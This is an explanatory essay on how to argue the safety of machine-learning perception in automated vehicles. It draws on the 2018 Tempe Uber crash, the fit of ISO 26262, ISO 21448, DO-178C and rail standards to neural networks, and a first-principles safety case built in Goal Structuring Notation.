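# Arguing the safety of machine-learning perception from first principles

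## Learned perception, safety standards and the 2018 problem

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle that uses camera, radar and other sensor data to maintain a description of what is nearby, where it is and how it is moving. Engineers usually build it around deep neural networks. These are trained models, meaning their behaviour comes from parameters fitted to example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The standards for safety-critical software predate this practice and were written for code that implements a specification. They leave open how to argue that a vehicle is safe when its description of the road comes from a trained model.

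Simon Burton, then chief expert for safety, reliability and availability at the German supplier Robert Bosch GmbH, described the problem in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, a University of York blog post dated 20 November 2018. Nobody had yet defined standards for developing safe machine-learning functions, he wrote, and the traditional ways of demonstrating software safety "do not transfer well". Engineers would have to argue safety from first principles. In the post's example, a network scores an object in one video frame as 83% pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it scores the same object as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign.

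### From labelled images to a list of objects

To train a network, people first draw a box around every object that matters in a large set of camera images and label each box with a class, such as pedestrian, car, cyclist or road sign. The network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at arbitrary values, so its first outputs are useless. For each batch of images, a training program computes a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's boxes and classes and the human ones. The program then works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. After many thousands of rounds, the outputs on the training images come close to the labels, though nobody has written a definition of a pedestrian. The developer of a car would then normally freeze the weights and test the network on labelled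 images that were not used in training.

For each new frame, the trained network outputs a list in which each entry holds the coordinates of a box and a score for each class. In many designs the scores add up to 100%, so Burton's object in the second frame had 7% left for everything other than pedestrian and road sign. Training does not guarantee that these scores are accurate probabilities. Of all the objects that a network scores at 83% pedestrian, the fraction that really are pedestrians can be much lower, and engineers have to measure it separately.

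To count errors, an evaluator needs a rule for when a reported box matches a labelled one. The evaluator usually divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts the match if this ratio, called the intersection over union, reaches a fixed value, often 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, a ratio of 0.6, so they match. If the network's box is 20 pixels off, the ratio falls to 0.33 and the evaluator records two errors, a false negative (a real pedestrian with no matching report) and a false positive (a reported pedestrian who isn't there).

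Suppose a whole frame, again with invented numbers, contains five labelled pedestrians, and the network reports six with scores above a threshold of 50%. Four of the six match labelled pedestrians, so there are one false negative and two false positives. Recall (the share of real pedestrians found) is 80%, and precision (the share of reports that are right) is 67%. If the missed pedestrian had a score of 26%, lowering the threshold to 25% would raise recall to 100%. But if the lower threshold also let through three more false detections, precision would drop to 50%. Whoever chooses the threshold has to balance the risk of missing people against the risk of braking for things that are not there.

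Counts like these give every frame and every pedestrian equal weight. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds, in which time a car at 45 mph moves about 67 centimetres. Losing a pedestrian for one frame may not matter if the network finds her again in the next, but losing her for sixty frames in a row while she steps off the kerb may kill her. Two networks with the same recall could differ in this way. The errors that matter for safety are hazardous misperceptions, which are errors or runs of errors that can cause a crash in the situation where they occur. Whether an error is hazardous depends on what the rest of the vehicle does with the list.

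### From the sensor to the brake

On 18 March 2018, eight months before Burton's post, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing with its own developmental driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the recorded data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash, and their account covers the whole process from sensing to braking.

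The perception software combined data from lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras. It labeled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (for unknown things) and tracked it over time to work out its speed and heading. A prediction step then used the object's label and past positions to generate possible paths for it. If a predicted path crossed the SUV's, the planning software changed the SUV's steering or speed, and in an emergency it could brake hard, within limits.

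The victim was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the SUV approached at about 44 mph. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
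| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing. The prediction step was designed to discard an object's tracking history whenever the label changed. So although she was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object and mostly assumed she was standing still. This is the same flicker as in Burton's example, and here it affected the braking.

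At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was 243 feet (74 metres) away. The system limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³. Stopping from 44.8 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres, 26 while the deceleration builds up and 16 at full braking, so the SUV had room to stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the predicted path put the pedestrian in front of the SUV, it was too close to stop within those limits. The system then held off braking for another second, a delay Uber's engineers had added because they were worried about false alarms.

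The NTSB found that factors other than perception also contributed to the death. The human operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and the investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. They also found the company's safety culture inadequate. But the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Safety engineers call a perception limit of this kind a functional insufficiency, meaning that the intended function can cause harm even when every part works.

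Whether a function is sufficient depends on where people use it, so developers define an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Uber's group limited its Tempe tests to mapped routes on urban and rural roads, at no more than 45 mph, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. It did not restrict lighting, so the domain included city roads at night. People cross such roads between junctions, but the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

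### How engineers argue that ordinary software is safe

The main standard for cars is ISO 26262. It covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains the standard's process plainly.

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the events or states that could lead to a crash and rate each by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily a driver could avert the harm. The ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. Loss of braking on all wheels is typically rated D and failed tail lights A. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. For each hazard, the engineers then state a safety goal, which is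 a top-level requirement that mitigates it. The goal and every requirement derived from it take on the hazard's ASIL.

For software, the ASIL sets how rigorous development must be, not a permitted error rate. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard's catalogue, including coding guidelines, design reviews and measures of how much of the code the tests exercise. The higher the ASIL, the more strongly these methods are recommended. The principle, as they put it, is that enough rigour in development can reduce the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

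The work follows the V model. Engineers work down the left side of the V, refining each safety goal into functional requirements, technical requirements, hardware and software requirements, and finally a design and code. They check each refinement against the specification one step above it. They then work up the right side, testing small units first and then larger assemblies.

For an electronic accelerator pedal, for example, the safety goal is that the car must not accelerate unless the driver demands it. To meet that goal, the design gives the pedal two independent sensors. A more detailed software requirement might then be to cut the engine to idle if the two readings differ by more than 5% for longer than 50 milliseconds. A reviewer can check the code against that requirement, and a tester can feed in mismatched signals and time the response.

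Safety requirements for perception can be refined only partway. "Do not hit pedestrians" can become "report every person in the vehicle's path within 60 metres", but nobody knows how to write the next step, which would specify what counts as a person in terms of pixels. Developers use a training set instead. Salay and Czarnecki argue that this is an inadequate substitute, because a training set is a finite collection of cases, with no guarantee that they represent the rest of the potentially infinite set of inputs a specification would cover. They add that training does not also verify the model, because it makes the model "correct" by construction with respect to its own training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm.

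The process ends in a safety case. Salay and Czarnecki, writing about ISO 26262, describe this as a documented argument that the developers followed the lifecycle steps with adequate rigour, including a trail from each hazard through goals and requirements to the test results. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines it more broadly, as a demonstration that a given system is acceptably safe in a given context. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for hand-written code, because rigour is the main reason people trust it. But a team can carry out every applicable step with a trained model and still have little idea how the network will score the next pedestrian.

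Safety engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Rectangles represent claims, parallelograms represent the reasoning that connects them, and circles represent references to evidence. Other symbols record context and assumptions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that putting an argument into the notation does not prove that it is true.

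### What an argument must contain and what standards can supply

A first-principles argument is a safety case in the wider sense, which derives its claims from the system's hazards and the causes of its errors. Compliance with standards is only one part of it. Burton and colleagues at Bosch published an outline of such an argument in 2017. In the University of York post, Burton described the strategy as finding the possible causes of poor performance and then defining measures to keep them from leading to hazardous events. Burton listed four causes: an incomplete understanding of the environment, subtle differences between the conditions of training and those of use, too little training data for critical situations, and weak robustness because the inputs are so complex.

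Some of the measures lie outside the network. Radar can run alongside cameras, and conventional algorithms alongside learned ones, so that one path compensates for the weaknesses of another, though Burton thought this would work only if engineers understood the limits of each path in depth. A plausibility check can flag a pedestrian who vanishes from the centre of the image within milliseconds, which would catch the drop from 83% to 26%. According to Burton, even with all these measures a perfect argument "will never be possible during design time", so developers have to keep monitoring performance in the field for weaknesses they missed and for assumptions about the environment that turn out to be wrong.

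Two questions are easy to confuse: what a good argument for the safety of learned perception must contain, and which standards can supply parts of it. The first answer depends on how vehicles crash and how trained models err, while the second changes as new standards are published. In 2018 even ISO 21448, the companion standard for functional insufficiencies, was still in preparation, so Burton's remark about missing standards was bound to become outdated. The case for arguing from first principles does not depend on that remark. Road vehicles are the main case for both questions because most of the literature concerns them.

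Opinions on how much established practice has to go differ partly because of temperament. Burton wrote of throwing away "a lot of our current approaches". In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues are milder. They think autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning carries out perception and decision-making. The two positions are closer than their wording suggests, since the Bosch outline of 2017 also kept adherence to ISO 26262 as a prerequisite, to deal with faults in the hardware and in the ordinary software around the network.

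## Why software safety standards fit learned perception poorly

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, depends on the idea that enough rigour in development makes the residual risk from software failure acceptable. Salay and Czarnecki call this the safety assurance principle. Developers follow good practice to prevent faults, verify and test the software to find those that remain, and design the system to tolerate any they miss. The evidence that the software is safe is largely about how people developed it.

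The process that software safety standards prescribe makes sense when a careful person could find the mistakes. That person needs a complete specification to compare the software with, readable code, and a division into units that stays the same from one version to the next. The harm must also come from a malfunction, because the process is designed to catch malfunctions. All four conditions are problematic for a neural network that detects pedestrians.

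### Specifying a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki try to specify what counts as a pedestrian. Their sufficient condition is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture. This misses people who are in a wheelchair, have an arm missing, or have their head hidden behind another object. A necessary condition is easier to find, since pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall, but litter bins also meet it. More rules would narrow the gap between the two conditions without closing it, because the rules use words like "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories of this kind, and that people also need examples.

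A vehicle has to predict where an obstacle will go, and the label it gives the obstacle affects that prediction, as it did in Tempe. But detecting that something is in the way may not require machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki think engineers could precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it with suitable sensors and signal processing. This requirement is also stronger than detecting pedestrians, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. Salay and Czarnecki would therefore have developers ask first whether ordinary programming can meet a safety requirement, and use machine learning only if it can't.

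Obstacles are not easy to specify either. In 2012, before deep networks were common in cars, *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues) described an emergency brake that relies on radar. The radar does not measure height, so the system can mistake a Coke can or a gully cover for a car.

Spanfelner and colleagues explain that the chain of requirements breaks because engineers lack a full specification for object recognition. For anti-lock brakes or stability control, physical models of the vehicle are complete enough to yield one. For recognising objects, engineers have only samples, and even thousands of hours of recorded driving leave most of what can happen on a road unspecified. Tests can show that an algorithm tuned on the samples runs as designed and handles those samples, but neither result establishes that the safety goal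 is met. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line fitted closely to a few points from a sine curve. No choice of slope and intercept will make the line match the rest of the curve.

The lack of a specification also changes what a failed test means. Part 6 requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki conclude that every failure on a known test case is serious at every ASIL. Programmers can meet this standard because they can fix every failure they know about. Developers of a trained model normally can't, and they expect some errors on the test set. ISO 26262 accepts a very low failure rate for hardware, since nobody can eliminate random hardware failures, but it has no matching allowance for software. A trained model is more like hardware in that its developers normally can't eliminate every failure. However, a worn part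 fails at random, while a network with frozen weights will normally make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image.

Where companies do write requirements for perception, retraining tends to make them out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, including engineers at Volvo, Scania and Zenseact, between March and June 2025. They identified a drift between the documented requirements and what the system had learned to do, and a growing validation backlog, as software updates came faster than they could be validated. Sixteen interviews, mostly from the Swedish industry, can't show how common the problem is or whether it has hurt anyone, but they suggest that a specification for a learned component needs constant upkeep even where it is only partial.

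### Reading the network

A reviewer of the accelerator-pedal software can find the line that compares the two sensor readings and check that the limit is 5%. A network has no such line, only weights, and nobody can tell by reading them how the network will respond to a woman pushing a bicycle. So code inspections and walk-throughs, in which people go through an implementation step by step, don't work on networks. Losing them matters because, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, everyone is an expert on pedestrians, so a person who could follow a pedestrian detector's logic would spot bad logic even without a written specification.

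Code coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise, fails in a different way. Engineers measure it partly to find code that no requirement explains. If every test of the pedal software feeds in matching sensor readings, the lines that cut the engine to idle never run, and the coverage tool flags them. A typical network's code has hardly any such branches, and it multiplies and adds in much the same order for every image. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a case in which one randomly picked input exercised 100% of the code. The weights determine the network's behaviour, but code coverage doesn't measure them. Spanfelner and colleagues had already warned that testing each neuron shows only that it works as a neuron.

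ISO 26262 also requires developers to keep components small and cohesive, so that an assessor can understand a complex system piece by piece. Researchers can sometimes find parts of a network that seem to have distinct functions. But *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) notes that this structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily if a team retrains on slightly different data. Even retraining on the same data can produce a network that behaves similarly but has a quite different internal structure, because training can settle on any of many solutions.

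After fixing a bug in one function, programmers can concentrate on that function and whatever depends on it. But if a team retrains a detector because it misses wheelchair users, the retraining may also change how the detector responds to cyclists, and the team can't rule this out by looking at which weights changed. Salay and colleagues conclude that parts of an earlier safety assessment are difficult to reuse. For similar reasons, they advise against training a single network to drive from raw sensor data, and their detailed assessment of the standard assumes that learned components are part of an ordinary programmed architecture.

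### Harm when nothing is broken

In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about an airbag. As Spanfelner and colleagues tell it, the designers had chosen acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction as the measurable sign of a crash. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag fired, which led to an accident. By their account, the software met its specification, and the fault lay in the designers' model of a crash, which was too simple.

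ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) provides the vocabulary for such cases. A functional insufficiency can be an inadequate specification of what the whole vehicle should do, or the inadequate specification or performance of an electrical or electronic element inside it. Either kind may do no harm for years, until a circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, turns it into dangerous behaviour. The airbag's insufficiency was a crash signal that did not distinguish a collision from a pothole, and the pothole was the triggering condition. ISO does not intend the standard for airbags, however, because engineers already have well-established ways to check them.

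The Tempe crash involved both kinds of insufficiency. The design did not account for jaywalkers, and the perception software kept changing how it labeled one. The triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

Spanfelner and colleagues think better engineering cannot remove functional insufficiencies altogether, however much sensors and computing power improve. An emergency brake that waited until a collision was physically unavoidable could act only a few hundred milliseconds before impact, which is too late to do much good. To make it brake earlier, its designers have to make assumptions about reaction times, tyres and what other drivers will do, and some of these will sometimes be wrong. Better technology also eases the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms but does not remove it.

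Because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, a perception component's ASIL can be a poor guide to the danger. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hands-off driving feature meant only for roads such as divided highways with clear lane markings. A perception component checks whether the road qualifies. If the component wrongly accepts a road, the feature can switch on and the driver may take her hands off the wheel where she needs to steer.

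Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, first analysed unintended activation under ISO 26262. They assigned no ASIL because the driver remains responsible for the car, so the feature needs only ordinary quality management. Under ISO 21448, they found that the same feature posed a hazard that could cause severe injuries and that drivers could normally, though not always, control. ISO 21448 requires developers to assess the residual risk of such a hazard. For their example, they assumed that this risk was above the acceptable limit. The example therefore shows that a dangerous component can receive no ASIL, but not how often this happens.

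### Counting the methods that still apply

Two studies from the University of Waterloo quantify the mismatch. In the earlier one, Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6, focusing on the 34 for single units, the level at which they assumed developers would use machine learning. They sorted these 34 by whether they apply to a trained model unchanged, apply with adaptation, or do not apply.

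Boundary value analysis works unchanged, because the tester needs only inputs and outputs. So does fault injection, since a tester can break links in a network or change weights at random and observe the effect. A walk-through needs adapting. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. About 40% of the 34 unit-level techniques fell into this last group, and the share hardly depended on how strongly the standard recommends them. Many of the highly recommended techniques still worked unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake.

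A year later Salay and Czarnecki asked which property of trained models does the damage. Of the 83 methods they now listed, 15 are for verification, meaning checks of a design or implementation against its specification, and 26 are for testing. For each group and each ASIL, they calculated the share of methods that survive when one property is missing:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here *a* is the ASIL and both sums run over all the methods *m* in the group. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if not. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. For example, if a group has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and the only one that still applies is a highly recommended one, the score is 2 / (2 + 2 + 1), or 0.40. Salay and Czarnecki then averaged the four ASILs' scores, which differed little.

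| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the methods in each group become unusable, because a reviewer has nothing to compare the design with and a tester doesn't know what the right output is. Losing interpretability affects verification much more than testing. Verification often means reading the implementation, or an analysis tool's report on it, and three quarters of these methods fail when nobody can understand what they read, whereas a tester who has the right answers can feed in images and compare outputs without looking inside.

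Pedestrian detectors lack both properties, a case the table does not cover. Its two rows still give limits for this case, if one assumes that a method remains usable without both properties exactly when it remains usable without each one separately. Between 0 and 0.26 of the verification methods then remain usable, compared with between 0.49 and 0.52 of the testing methods, so testing has to provide most of the safety evidence.

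Even that is probably generous, because C(m) measures only whether a method can be used, not how much it reveals. The testing group lost just 3%, so most of its five coverage measures must have been counted as usable, although one image may be enough to reach full code coverage of a network. Both studies also depend on a few researchers' judgement of each method, and a different team could have judged some methods differently. The missing specification and the opaque implementation would still be obstacles.

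### What ISO 26262 still does

Despite these results, much of the standard still applies. About 60% of the unit-level techniques in the 2017 study apply directly or could be adapted, and Salay and Czarnecki found that most of the standard's architectural-level mechanisms for detecting and handling errors also suit learned components. A perception system also contains cameras, processors, memory and a lot of conventional code, all of which can fail in ordinary ways.

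*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses ISO 26262 for hardware failures and software bugs, and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, for learned components. It accepts that perception will sometimes deviate from its requirements, provided that engineers describe the deviations quantitatively and account for them in a later statistical validation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still treats ISO 26262 as the functional-safety baseline for production vehicles, with ISO/PAS 8800 tailoring and extending it for AI.

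Salay and colleagues also argue that failure analysis, in which engineers trace how a fault in one part could lead to harm, hardly needs to change. Machine learning brings new faults, such as a badly chosen network layout or a poor training set. But these faults can only make the component give a wrong output for some input, and most failures of ordinary software take the same form. The argument is convincing about how a wrong output affects the rest of the vehicle. It helps less with how often wrong outputs occur and in what order, which mattered in Tempe.

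The mismatch may be mostly a matter of wording. The rule about variable names is meant to prevent confusion that could hide bugs, so Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers choose which to use. This would also help with other programming styles, since much of Part 6 is written for languages like C.

The 2018 study applied the idea to all of Part 6. Where the standard calls for complete software safety requirements, Salay and Czarnecki proposed that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and add explicit requirements for the data. This approach is weak where it relies on "accepted" practices. They found that most good practices for machine learning had yet to achieve consensus at the time, and they called the lack of accepted design principles a gap in safety assurance. Rewording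 the rules also leaves the safety assurance principle in place. Engineers have long experience that rigorous development makes ordinary software safer, but for a pedestrian detector, somebody would still have to show that a given amount of rigour reduces missed pedestrians enough.

In 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues proposed a more modest approach. Developers would follow ISO 26262 wherever they can write a clear specification, and show statistically that the residual risk from the remaining insufficiencies is small enough. For the radar brake, they could estimate how often a can lies at a critical angle and distance while the car approaches at a critical speed. Or they could run the finished system on a large set of recorded drives and count the errors. Either way, they would compare the result with a violation rate set in advance, and keep checking it after the car went on sale. Four of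 the paper's six authors worked at Bosch, where Burton and colleagues published their outline of a safety argument five years later.

### The same gap in aircraft and trains

Aviation has run into the same difficulty with different standards. Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, which lists objectives they must meet and sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. In 2021 a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE examined whether DO-178C and related standards are compatible with machine learning, and published its findings in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the committee found traditional development assurance insufficient on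 its own.

Dmitriev and colleagues identify which DO-178C objectives developers can't meet for a trained network. They treat the network as a set of low-level software requirements, from which a programmer writes code. The standard calls for developers to trace such requirements to higher-level requirements, but nobody can say which weights implement which function. For the same reason, nobody can show that tests cover these requirements. Reviewers also can't check their accuracy or consistency by reading them.

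Yet Dmitriev and colleagues argue that developers can meet every objective at Level D, the least critical level for which the standard sets software objectives. The objectives for low-level requirements don't apply there. The argument holds if one accepts this way of organising the work, and it gives industry an approach it can use now. But the network passes because Level D doesn't require anyone to examine its internal workings. The problem returns at Levels A to C, where the objectives for low-level requirements do apply.

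The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed to a case of this kind. As a low-risk trial, the avionics company Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore a poor recommendation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company documented the network's design, training data and test results. The FAA then agreed, within its existing process, on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The European regulator will initially accept no learned components at the two most critical levels, and an international standard due in mid-2026 was to begin with Levels C and D only. A pedestrian detector in a driverless car belongs nearer the top of such a scale.

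Railway developers have less guidance. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, mentions AI, but Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find no guidance in it on when developers may use AI or how to certify it. They see the same problems with tracing, coverage and review as in aircraft, and think engineers can partly solve them. Engineers can handle requirements for the computer and the code that executes the network through the usual process. For the perception task, they suggest dividing the ODD into many small, precisely described pieces, each with its own requirements, training data and tests.

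This would let a team show that it had trained and tested the network for, say, a person on the track in fog, but not which weights are responsible for detecting that person. There is also no generally accepted way to measure how thoroughly tests exercise a network's internals. Thomas and Conrad estimate that such measures might bring a single learned component to a level comparable with ordinary quality management, or possibly to an initial level of safety integrity. That is too low for most safety-critical uses, so the rest of the system would have to make up the difference.

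European rail rules give a developer three ways to justify a risk: follow an accepted code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in service, or estimate the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad know of no universally accepted code for safety-critical systems with machine learning, in rail or any other industry. Driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. The developer therefore has to estimate the risk explicitly, with help from whichever existing rules still apply.

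## What a safety argument from first principles claims

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017), published a year before the blog post, set out a first-principles argument as a structure of numbered claims and assumptions. Its example is a neural network that detects objects in camera images for a self-driving car's collision-avoidance system. The manufacturer trains the network before release, and every car gets the same version. A network that kept learning separately in each car would be much harder to validate. Burton and his colleagues expected the industry to start with narrow functions like this detector, because other parts of the car can check the results.

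### Why compliance or high accuracy is not enough

In a compliance argument, developers don't have to explain why the activities a standard requires are enough for their particular system. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds this gap in DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, which has 71 objectives for the most critical software but no explicit account of why meeting them makes an aircraft safe. Experience partly fills the gap in aviation, where Rushby could report that nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, although some had resulted from faulty requirements. Developers of learned pedestrian detectors had no comparable record to rely on.

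The alternative is to start from how the design controls the risk. Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) took this approach for the systems that protect the Large Hadron Collider in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*. They call this a "product" argument, as opposed to a "process" argument. A first-principles argument is mainly about the product, but it still needs some evidence about process, for instance that the testers used the same software that went into the car.

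A high accuracy figure is evidence about the product, but it isn't a safety argument. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in wheelchairs. A network that misses all 20, and 80 of the others, still has a recall of 99%. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg conclude in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* that overall accuracy is not a sufficient criterion for safety and that developers must also assess the causes of errors. In the wheelchair example, the cause might be a training set with almost no wheelchair users. An engineer who knew this could predict where the car would be dangerous, but couldn't do so from the recall figure alone.

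In a later blog post, Burton wrote about throwing away many current approaches. Read alongside the 2017 paper, this remark applies to a fairly small group of methods, such as coding guidelines and code coverage. The paper keeps ISO 26262 as a prerequisite, and its safety case and GSN diagram also come from established practice, so taking the remark literally would mean discarding work that the paper depends on.

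### The premises

The argument has one top claim, which rests on a context, three assumptions, a strategy and five sub-claims.

| Label | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Top claim | The residual risk from functional insufficiencies in object detection is acceptable |
| C1 | Context | The functional and performance requirements for object detection |
| A1 | Assumption | The operating profile, such as which objects occur and how often |
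| A2 | Assumption | The quality of the inputs, such as camera resolution |
| A3 | Assumption | The chosen type of network is capable of meeting the requirements |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over the causes of functional insufficiencies |
| G2 | Sub-claim | The environment is well defined and the training data reflect it |
| G3 | Sub-claim | The function is robust against distributional shift |
| G4 | Sub-claim | The function behaves uniformly over critical classes of situations |
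| G5 | Sub-claim | The function is robust against differences between the training and execution platforms |
| G6 | Sub-claim | The function is robust against changes in the system around it |

G1 does not cover malfunctions, which need a separate argument, for example one based on ISO 26262. It also covers only the detector, so someone still has to work out how much risk the whole car may pose and how much of that risk the detector may contribute. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann regarded this as a significant unsolved problem outside the scope of their paper.

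C1 defines "acceptable" in measurable terms. A typical requirement would be to locate people from a distance X1, with a lateral accuracy X2, a false negative rate X3 and a false positive rate X4. These values can depend on the car's speed or on the time left before a collision. The paper doesn't specify any of the four, and engineers have to derive them from the risk of the whole vehicle.

The assumptions come from an approach called design by contract, in which engineers specify a component's behaviour only for conditions that they list. A1 would fail if a car designed for streets with few people on the carriageway drove into a town on market day. A2 can fail because distant people take up too few pixels. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a person half a metre wide at a distance of 100 metres is about 8 pixels wide in the image, and a child's leg 10 centimetres wide is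 less than 2. If C1 requires detection at that distance and 8 pixels are too few, training cannot solve the problem.

A3 is harder to support, because the best evidence that a type of network can meet C1 is a network that does, and a team that had one would no longer need the assumption. Until then, the team is betting on the method. If A3 is false, the team may not find out for a long time, because it will see the miss rate stay above X3 and probably blame the data.

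S1 covers the causes of error. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann took causes that earlier researchers had described and turned each into a sub-claim that the developers have dealt with that cause.

G2 fails when dangerous situations are missing from the training data. Children rarely run out from between parked cars, and nobody can safely collect thousands of real examples, so the data may contain too few for a network to learn from. Showing that a data set is good enough is also hard.

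G3 concerns distributional shift, a difference between the data used for training or testing and the data the network receives in use. Even data that matched the road when the team recorded them go out of date. Suppose rental e-scooters arrive in a city after training. Their riders stand upright like pedestrians but can travel at more than 5 metres per second, and a car that labels them as pedestrians may predict that they will move at walking pace. According to the paper, people will also change their behaviour once automated cars are around them, so the cars would cause some of the shift.

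The drop in the pedestrian's score from 83% to 26% between two nearly identical frames is a failure of G4. Researchers can cause such failures on purpose with adversarial examples, which are inputs that look unchanged to a person but make a network give a completely different answer with high confidence. In 2017 it was unclear how often they occurred naturally. The paper still describes them as useful because they show that a network can attach importance to the wrong features of an image.

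G5 and G6 cover engineering details that are easy to overlook. The car may filter or buffer images differently from the training computer, so a pedestrian who scores 52% on the computer may score 48% in the car, below the 50% threshold. If most of the pedestrian images come from one test site, the network may also learn to rely on that site's fence. For G6, the manufacturer might put the same network into a van whose camera sits 60 centimetres higher, so that people close to the vehicle look different. Software updates belong here too, because retraining can introduce new errors even when overall performance improves. The paper therefore requires a new version to handle every situation that the previous one handled safely.

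For evidence, the paper suggests measures of data coverage, methods for explaining what the network has learned, estimates of its uncertainty, tests, and checks while the car is driving. Each sub-claim would need more than one of these. The paper does not present the example as a complete safety case.

### Does the top claim follow?

If sub-claims such as G2 to G6 are true, they guarantee the claim above them in a deductive step but only make it likely in an inductive one. Hawkins (2025) points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that most safety arguments are inductive.

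Rushby wants to confine induction to the bottom of the argument, where engineers judge whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a sub-claim, and to make every step above that deductive. A reviewer can test a deductive step by looking for a case in which the sub-claims are true and the claim is false. Rushby sees no clear criterion for judging inductive steps, which tempts people writing the argument to add supporting material just in case. He called his proposal radical and left open whether it would work in practice.

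The step from G2–G6 to G1 fails this test. Suppose the people who labelled the images often drew no box around pedestrians half hidden by parked cars. The images represent the road well, and the network is stable, runs identically in the car and uses the original camera, but it has learned to ignore half-hidden pedestrians. A defender could stretch G2 or G4 to include labelling errors, but if every missing cause were handled this way, the sub-claims together would mean little more than that the detector works.

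*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives two conditions for a deductive argument over a list. The list must be complete, and the claim must distribute over its items, meaning that establishing it for each item establishes it for the whole. If a team can't yet justify a condition, the paper suggests adding it as a side claim without evidence, as a reminder that something is missing.

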